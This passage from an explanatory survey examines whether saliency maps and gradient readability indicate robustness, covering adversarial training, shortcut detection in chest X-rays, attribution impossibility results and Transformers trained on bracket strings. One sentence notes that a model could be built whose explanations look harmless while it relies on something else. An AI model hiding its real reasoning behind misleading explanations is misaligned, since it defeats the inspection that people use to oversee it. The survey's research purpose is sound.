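They tested how well the link holds by training networks with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which makes attacks harder. Varying the penalty gave them 16 networks for MNIST and seven versions of an ImageNet classifier. For each network, they created 1,000 adversarial examples with three attacks and compared the median distance between the original and adversarial images with the median alignment, |x·∇f|/‖∇f‖. On ImageNet, alignment rose with robustness for all three attacks. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. They conclude that the relationship holds on average and is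 stronger in more linear models.

Alignment is only a rough measure of readability. A map that copied the whole photograph would have perfect alignment but would not show which part mattered. On MNIST, black pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to w·x even if the network relies on a region being blank.

### Why robust training cleans up the gradient

Srinivas and colleagues give a more general explanation. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, roughly a thin curved sheet called a manifold. Changing a photograph along the sheet gives another plausible photograph, while moving it off the sheet adds something like static. They call a model off-manifold robust if its response to random noise pointing off the sheet is small compared with its response to random noise in all directions. They prove that, for very small noise, the ratio of these responses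 equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the sheet. A model is therefore robust to such noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the sheet.

For the sensors, the "sheet" is the line x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>, and the squared length of the gradient splits into a part along the line and a part off it:

$$\|w\|^2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)^2$$

The off-line part accounts for 98% of the total for the weights (−3, 4), 14% for (0.7, 0.3) and none for (0.5, 0.5). The training data fix only the sum of the weights, so training that penalises long gradients can remove the off-line part without losing accuracy, whereas shrinking the other part would worsen the fit. Srinivas and colleagues use this argument to explain why robust training removes the noisy part of the gradient, even though the penalty applies equally in all directions.

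They add that a gradient is readable when it picks out the signal, meaning the parts of the image that carry information about the label. They prove that the best possible classifier for a data source has such gradients. In their example, cats and dogs appear against varied backgrounds, so only the animal is signal. On the farms, however, grass predicts the label, so it is also signal. A classifier could therefore resist small perturbations and have a gradient that clearly picks out the grass, yet fail to recognize the cow on the beach.

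In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, at many strengths and with ten seeds each. They used another network to estimate which directions lay along the sheet. To score readability, they compared each gradient with one from a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned how to make a noisy picture more typical of its class. They found three regimes:

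- Weak robustness: the model is accurate but sensitive to off-manifold noise, and its gradients look noisy.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: the model is accurate and ignores most off-manifold noise. Its gradients are at their most readable.
- Excessive robustness: the model also stops responding to changes along the sheet. Its accuracy falls steeply, and its gradients become less readable again.

An unreadable gradient can therefore mean too little robustness or too much, though too much would also lower accuracy, which a developer would notice. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best possible classifier.

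Ignoring off-manifold changes helps a model resist an attacker who adds noise, but a natural shift can also move inputs off the manifold. For example, if the second sensor is wired backwards, the readings move entirely off the line, and the model with weights (0.5, 0.5), the most robust and best aligned in the table above, always predicts 0.

### Training a model to have readable gradients

Readable gradients may accompany robustness without causing it, so training a model to have them might not make it robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) tested this with a training objective that rewards both correct labels and input gradients that point in the same direction as target gradients, one for each image and class. The method never trains on perturbed images.

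Since nobody knows the right target gradients, Ganz and colleagues tried several. A simple one points from the image towards the average of all training images in the class. A more complex one uses a diffusion model to estimate how to change a slightly noisy version of the image to make the class more probable. They checked by eye that changing images along the trained models' gradients produced features of the new class.

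They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, in two tests. One allowed a perturbation of length 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 2.3/255 per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. The other allowed each value to change by up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a conventional image network, and the vision transformer is a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

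| Network | Training | No attack | Length 0.5 | 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Class-average gradients | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion gradients | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, 8/255 per value | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
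| Vision transformer | Class-average gradients | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer | Diffusion gradients | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, length 0.5 | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |

Training for readable gradients clearly raised accuracy under attack, and on the transformer, training with diffusion gradients beat adversarial training against perturbations of length 0.5. Increasing the weight on gradient alignment made gradients more readable and models more robust. The method also worked on VGG networks and on MLP-Mixer, a design without convolutions or attention. But the transformer trained with class-average gradients fits poorly with the claim that readable gradients imply robustness. Ganz and colleagues report that its gradients were better aligned than the ordinary transformer's, yet it misclassified almost every input under the 8/255 attack.

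The robustness could be partly false. Most attacks follow the model's gradient, which this method trains directly, so an attack might fail because the gradient is misleading rather than because adversarial examples are hard to find. Several results count against this. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients. Stronger attacks also worked much better, as properly functioning attacks should. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the permitted change, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained with diffusion gradients fell from 55.4% to 30.4% on the length test and from 24.0% to 1.9% on the per-value test. This ResNet-18 also did better than the network adversarially trained at length 0.5 in tests that searched for blurs and contrast reductions that would fool the model.

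Ganz and colleagues do not report an adaptive attack, which is one designed specifically to defeat their method. Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so the accuracies in the table are upper limits. A better attack seems unlikely to remove the whole rise from 0% to 55%, but it could change the comparison with adversarial training.

It is also unclear whether readability made the models robust. The direction towards a class average r is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², a score that falls smoothly with distance from r. The diffusion targets estimate the gradient of the best possible classifier for noisy images, which has to tolerate noise. In both cases, training towards the target may have made the model smoother as well as more readable, and a smoother model is harder to attack.

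### A classifier with the same labels and different gradients

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) shows that a gradient at a single input cannot by itself establish robustness. Its theorem states that for any two-class classifier and any continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable function g, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label as the original but has the gradient of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

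The construction is simple. Suppose a classifier labels pairs (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) by the sign of x<sub>1</sub>, and let g be sin x<sub>2</sub>.

1. Where x<sub>1</sub> is positive, use the score sin x<sub>2</sub> + 1.1, which is always positive.
2. Where x<sub>1</sub> is negative, use sin x<sub>2</sub> − 1.1, which is always negative.
3. Within 0.01 of the boundary, multiply the score by 100 times the distance to the boundary, so that it passes through zero without a jump.

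The labels still depend only on x<sub>1</sub>. But outside the band the gradient is (0, cos x<sub>2</sub>), so a feature attribution assigns all the importance to x<sub>2</sub>, which has no effect on the label. Because the two classifiers give every input the same label, each input is as far from a different label as before. So one can give a brittle classifier readable gradients, or a robust one noisy gradients, without changing its robustness.

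The example also shows how false robustness arises. At the input (0.05, 0), an attacker who follows the gradient changes only x<sub>2</sub>. This can lower the score from 1.1 to 0.1 but never below zero, so the attack fails. Yet lowering x<sub>1</sub> by slightly more than 0.05 changes the label.

This proves that such classifiers exist, but ordinary training may not produce anything so contrived. Black and colleagues, however, found that networks trained with different seeds often have quite different gradients. The construction also depends on a very steep band, where the gradient reaches a length of about 210. If x<sub>1</sub> ranges from −10 to 10, only one random input in a thousand falls in the band, so a developer who inspects a few maps will probably miss it.

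A limit on the gradient's length over a whole region is much stronger evidence of robustness. If the length never exceeds L, any perturbation that changes the label must be at least |f(x)|/L long, because a shorter one cannot bring the score to zero. For the input above, a limit of 210 guarantees a distance of only 0.005, while a limit of 1 would guarantee 1.1. The guarantee holds whether or not the gradient is readable.

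### Readable gradients with little robustness

Even without such a construction, readable gradients are a poor guide to how robust a model is. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially with different perturbation limits. All of the classifiers had gradients that clearly resembled the input photograph, including those trained with a limit of only 1/255. The table gives their accuracy in percent under a ten-step gradient attack.

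| Limit in training | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

The model trained at 1/255 is far more robust than the ordinary one against the weaker attack but has almost no resistance to the stronger one. A readable gradient therefore helps distinguish models with some robust training from models with none, but a developer who needs resistance to changes of 8/255 can't tell from the map whether a model has it. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so finer differences in readability might still track robustness.

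In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) help explain why even a tiny perturbation affects which classifier adversarial training produces. They study networks with one hidden layer, using an objective closely related to adversarial training, as the data and the network grow and the permitted perturbation shrinks to zero. They prove that the solutions approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate classifiers, has the lowest combined gradient size and complexity.

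When the attacker has a per-pixel limit, the relevant gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Penalising this sum tends to push many entries to zero, which leaves a sparse map. For the input (1, 2), a linear model with the aligned gradient (1, 2) withstands a change of 5/3, or 1.67, in each feature. A model with the gradient (0, 1), which gives the smaller feature no weight, withstands a change of 2. Lunk and colleagues also show maps from ResNet-50, a much deeper network than their proof covers. The map becomes sparser as the perturbation limit in training shrinks, but it is noisy without adversarial training.

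Aggarwal and colleagues also tested performance on shifted data. They trained classifiers on photographs of house numbers and tested them on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The ordinary model got 54.0% right. The four adversarially trained models got 76.0%, 75.7%, 77.3% and 69.3%, in order of increasing perturbation limit, so the one trained against the largest perturbations improved least. When they trained on MNIST and tested on another set of handwritten digits, the strongest adversarial training gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training (74.0% against 75.1%), while a milder version reached 82.4%.

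In these tests, resistance to attack was a poor predictor of which adversarially trained model would best handle a natural shift in the data. The improvement also didn't depend on adversarial training, since adding random noise to the house-number images during training raised accuracy on MNIST to as much as 74.7%.

### Whether the clearer maps are more faithful

A readable map need not be faithful. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) asked whether robust models produce maps that are more faithful as well as more plausible. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18, another trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. They drew maps with six methods, using images from CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets.

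Two common tests of faithfulness gave contradictory results. One removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly accuracy falls, and the other starts from a blank image and restores those pixels. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did worst on the removal test for two of the three models but best on the restoration test for all three. Nielsen and colleagues suspect this happens because blanking out pixels creates images unlike any in the training data.

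Nielsen and colleagues' own test, EvalAttAI, instead repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image. They count a map as more faithful if the model's accuracy falls faster than it does with random noise. By this measure, the robust models' maps were not consistently more faithful across methods and datasets, although the Bayesian network's maps were the most faithful when made with the plain input gradient.

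This result is weak evidence about adversarial training, since none of the models were adversarially trained. The test also mixes faithfulness with robustness. For a linear model, the gradient correctly describes how each feature affects the output, so the sensor models with weights (−3, 4) and (0.5, 0.5) both have faithful maps. Suppose the readings start at (1, 1) and each step moves them against the gradient by a tenth of the gradient's length. The first model's output drops from 1 to −1.5 in one step, while the second model's takes 20 steps to reach zero. A test based on how fast predictions change would give the brittle model a better score for an equally accurate explanation. Nielsen and colleagues adjust for each model's response to random noise, but a model can be robust to random noise and still be sensitive to changes along its gradient.

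## Using explanations to find reliance on shortcuts

Readable gradients are weak evidence about natural shifts. The content of an explanation can be stronger evidence. For example, anyone who reads the green-pixel rule can foresee that it will fail on the beach. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, to show that an image classifier was identifying wolves by a snowy background. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues called models that rely on such shortcuts "Clever Hans predictors", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite both as work suggesting that explanations are effective for finding shortcuts.

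Getting from a map to a forecast takes four steps, each with its own assumptions.

1. The explanation shows a feature that the model uses. This assumes that the explanation is faithful and that the feature is present in the inputs someone inspects. A map of a cow on a beach cannot highlight grass.
2. A person recognises the feature. This assumes that it is visible and that the map separates it from other features in the same place. If a map highlights a cow's flank, the model could be responding to the outline, the colour or the texture.
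3. The person judges whether the feature will still predict the label in use. This assumes that the person understands the task and knows roughly what the new conditions will be.
4. If the feature will stop predicting the label, the person expects the model to fail. This assumes that the model depends on the feature heavily enough for its loss to change predictions.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier works in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "cow" and the probability of "not cow". It adds 4 for a cow's outline and 1 for grass, and subtracts the same amounts when they are absent. For a cow on the beach, it computes 4 − 1 = 3, which is a 95% probability of "cow". A second classifier with the two weights swapped computes −3, or 5%. A faithful map of either classifier includes the grass, but only the second misclassifies the cow on the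 beach.

Finding no shortcut in the maps is evidence of robustness only if inspecting them would probably have revealed any shortcut that existed. That depends on the people inspecting the maps as well as on the explanation method, but robustness research has paid little attention to people. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarise 380 papers and list the lack of human-centred work among the gaps.

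### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, supported the argument with experiments as well as maps. Other researchers had recently reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high performance, and DeGrave and colleagues trained the same kind of network in the same way. The positive cases came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from published figures and websites, and the negative cases came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly in this data.

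The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks presumably lost half of their margin above 0.5, not half of their correct diagnoses. The gap remained with simpler models, and also when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The second result makes it unlikely that the gap arose because the two datasets defined the disease differently.

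To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients. This method gradually changes a reference image into the X-ray under study. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the total change in that pixel. It then averages over many reference images, in this case negative X-rays from the training data.

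Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections. Others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. An image generator trained to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse, altered the lungs in medically sensible ways but also added and removed markers.

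DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. The increase multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to take a predicted probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

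This is good evidence that the networks relied on markers and on the patient's position, but weaker evidence that maps can predict failure, because DeGrave and colleagues saw the drop in performance before they looked for its cause. They also had reason to suspect markers, since an earlier study had found that networks can use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia. The figures for the marker swap come from one pair of images, so they do not show how much of the lost performance was due to markers.

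A test at another hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at both familiar and new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model can gain from guessing the patient's sex in both. They infer that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure this. They showed that networks can detect sex across hospitals, but not that the COVID-19 classifiers were doing so. The patient's position did seem to be a shortcut that carried over to new hospitals.

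The audit eventually covered hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave explained there that other researchers had published training instructions instead of trained models, so the team trained many versions to reflect the variation between training runs. But the gap appeared with every architecture the team tried, as one would expect when a shortcut works on the training data, so comparing retrained copies might well not have revealed it.

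Later studies of COVID-19 have used maps as a routine check. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues' warning about external tests and presents maps that mostly highlight lung lesions. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps consistently highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, but some also highlighted heart-monitor wiring, breathing tubes and annotations. The paper rightly calls this only possible reliance on shortcuts, because the maps can't show how much the wiring matters without an editing experiment like the marker swap.

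### Whether the map depends on the model

A saliency map can reveal a model's shortcuts only if it depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do. They drew a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and redrew the map at each step. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

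Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces sharp images. These images hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized, and when the model was trained on shuffled labels, they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any classifier, produces very similar images.

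Integrated Gradients, which works like Expected Gradients with a single reference image, and the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input both gave mixed results. After the weights in several blocks of an ImageNet classifier were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in these maps, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original maps. A row of four pixels with values (0, 1, 1, 0) shows why.

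| Weights | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (0.3, −2, 1.5, 0.8) | (0, −2, 1.5, 0) |
| Random | (−1, 0.4, −0.9, 2) | (0, 0.4, −0.9, 0) |

Both products are zero where the image is black, so anyone who looks only at the size of the scores sees the two middle pixels highlighted each time. That pattern comes from the image. The model's contribution is mostly in the signs and relative sizes of the scores, which are harder to judge by eye.

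Failing the test may be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, because it highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. If an image contains only one object, a map that highlights it may look right whatever the network has learned.

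Passing the test does not make a map faithful either. If the pixel ranking of a faithful map is reversed, so that the most important pixel becomes the least, the map is as wrong as possible but still changes when the weights do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a newer kind of image network, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. This result supports the claim that the maps depend on the weights, but not the paper's stronger suggestion that the model really uses the highlighted regions.

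### Planted shortcuts

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data so that they could check maps against a known answer. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. After training, they added the same mark to images that the model had not assigned to that class, and counted how many switched to it. They counted a model as reliant on the shortcut if more than 85% of those images switched. A clean model had to stay below 10% for every class and all three marks.

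They compared maps using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and over 0.75 high. The table gives results for the hospital tag. Its middle columns compare maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The last column compares the reliant model's maps with the clean model's on images without the tag.

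| Task | Method | Reliant model's map against the ideal map | Clean model's map against the ideal map | Two models' maps, no tag in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hand | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knee | Input gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dog breed | Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
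| Dog breed | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they also seem to highlight it when the model ignores it. For dog breeds, the clean model's gradient maps resemble the ideal map slightly more than the reliant model's do, so a highlighted tag is no evidence of reliance there. Part of the resemblance may come from empty background, since the ideal map is blank apart from the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A shortcut that affects a large part of the image has no small region for a map to highlight. Real shortcuts may also affect much of the image. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

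They take the last column as evidence that the maps give no warning when the inspector doesn't know of the shortcut and sees only images without it. The numbers support this less clearly than they claim. For input gradients, similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 are weak by their own rule, so the two models' maps do differ. But a developer has only one of the two models and can't make that comparison. Two clean models trained with different seeds might also differ as much, given how much gradients varied between seeds in Black and colleagues' work. On the other hand, a developer who has the training data can inspect tagged images, and this measure covers only the case where they can't.

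An experiment with 200 people tests the question more directly. About half had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-specified concept, such as stripes. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives median ratings.

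| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model that relied on the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who do not already suspect the shortcut, which is fair if working means getting people to reject the model. But without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the reliant model a median rating of 3 and the clean model a 4, while people who saw no explanation gave both a median of 4. The explanations apparently made people hesitate, which is useful if it leads to more testing.

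TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the maps in the researchers' own measurements, but the user has to name the concept first. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for reliant and clean models looked alike. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective on unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on this task, also by comparing models that have the shortcut with models that don't.

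Nobody designed the models in these experiments to deceive, but someone could build a model whose explanations look harmless while it relies on something else.

### What an attribution can leave open

Some methods come with mathematical guarantees. DeGrave and colleagues chose Expected Gradients partly because, they write, methods of this type provably assign importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of guarantee does not settle the questions people usually ask. Their theorem covers every feature attribution that is complete and linear. Write φ<sub>j</sub>(x) for the score of feature j, f for the model and μ for the baseline, the distribution of reference inputs. A method is complete if

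$$\sum_j \varphi_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

so that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. So does Expected Gradients, which matches the general form of Integrated Gradients that Bilodeau and colleagues define.

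Suppose x<sub>1</sub> is the brightness of the hospital tag, measured upwards from 0 for black, and the model adds some function of x<sub>1</sub> to functions of the other features. The baseline has x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and the image has x<sub>1</sub> = 1. The score for x<sub>1</sub> must then equal the function's value at 1 minus its value at 0, regardless of its values at any other brightness.

| Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 | Value at 1.1 | Score | Effect of a slightly brighter tag |
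|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | Output rises |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | Output falls |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Output falls |

If the model ignores the tag at every brightness, the score is guaranteed to be 0. But a score of 0 doesn't show that the model ignores the tag, because the score can also be 0 when the tag has a real effect. A score of 2 is compatible with any effect, including none.

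The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The models under consideration must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with many different behaviours further away, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. The user tries to decide from the scores alone between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "sensitive to the tag" and "insensitive to the tag". Bilodeau and colleagues rate a decision rule by how often it is right in the worst case under each possibility. Tossing a coin is right half the time under both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee doing better than guessing.

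That result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that maps of ordinary trained networks are usually uninformative. It also doesn't apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient when the question is about a vanishingly small change. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It avoids this problem by scoring groups of features together, which makes sense for a tag made of many pixels.

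Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the markers, as did Adebayo and colleagues when they added a tag to images and counted how many switched class. Neither experiment needed a saliency map. If adding a tag changes the prediction on at least 3% of images, trying it on 100 random ones has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one change, without any labeling. But someone has to think of the tag first. Maps are most useful for suggesting what to edit, and a false alarm then takes only a few more runs of the model to rule out.

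### Relying on a model without looking inside

In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, the philosopher Juan Durán argues that people can be justified in relying on a model without any account of its workings. He builds on the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to give good results. He looks for indicators of a model's reliability outside the model. Some are technical, such as validation against real data and the past success of the same algorithm. Others concern scientific practice, including the developers' expertise and whether the output fits with established knowledge. The rest are social, such as open debate among scientists about whether to accept a result.

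Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. It achieved an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán holds that showing how the network measures faces would explain its output but give no reason to believe it. The network's lack of connection to anything known about crime discredits it, and anyone can see that without examining how the network works.

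This is a weakness in the case for explanations, but in the shortcut argument a person already judges whether the highlighted feature should matter. Durán accepts in a footnote that a defender of explanations could use them in this way, comparing the features a model uses with existing knowledge in the field.

Durán's view has more difficulty accounting for robustness. A record of success is evidence about the conditions in which the model was used, and the green-pixel rule would have an excellent record on the farms. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had been successful in the United States, although he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgement.

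His other indicators can work better than a track record because experts can ask what will change. With the chest X-rays, for example, a description of the data was enough, without a saliency map, to show the danger of taking all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. However, DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, where they expected fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region and the same research team had published them. These networks also did well on held-out images from their own collections and badly on images from elsewhere, and it took a test on outside data to discover this.

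## Predicting behaviour on unseen data from a model's internals

DeGrave and colleagues knew that their networks failed at other hospitals before they looked for the cause. In a stricter test of explanation as a sign of robustness, researchers first inspect a model using only in-distribution data, then predict how it will behave on shifted data and check the prediction. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran this test on a task where they could specify in advance two rules a model might learn.

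### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. A counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could use either rule to label them all correctly.

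The rules disagree about the string `())(()`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The counting rule accepts it because it has three brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because by position 3 the string has closed two brackets and opened only one. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. Their shifted test set consists of 1,000 strings that only the counting rule accepts. They count "false" as the right answer, so a model that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

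The models had one, two or three layers and differed in width, random seeds and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. All of them labelled at least 99% of new in-distribution strings correctly. On the shifted strings, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, and changing only a seed sometimes changed which rule a model followed. Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule on the shifted strings and instead accepted any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this test for in-distribution strings, because it often gives the wrong label for them.

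### What the researchers looked for

An attention head is a part of a Transformer that sets how much information each position draws from the others. These models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how much weight each head placed on each bracket from that marker.

A head tracks violations on a string if the weights it gives to violations are either all above or all below some threshold, with the weights of all the other brackets on the opposite side. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. In the in-distribution data, both rules reject all such strings because the totals differ. A model can therefore label these strings correctly without finding the violations, so a head that finds them suggests that the model has learned more than counting.

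Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always favours violations. A sign-matching head favours violations if the last bracket is a violation, and non-violations otherwise.

| String | Data | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())())` | In-distribution | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
| `())(((` | In-distribution | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
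| `())(()` | Shifted | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Of the models with a hierarchical head on in-distribution data, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

### How well the heads predicted the rule

One-layer models never learned the nesting rule and never had hierarchical heads. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head rejected more than half of the shifted strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. In this population, the presence of a hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a model learned the nesting rule, while its absence is much weaker evidence that the model learned the counting rule.

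Li and colleagues also compared the head with other information a developer would have, using AUC to measure how well each ranked nesting models above the others. They held out models at random in one test and every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay in the other.

| Information used | AUC, random models held out | AUC, whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
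| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
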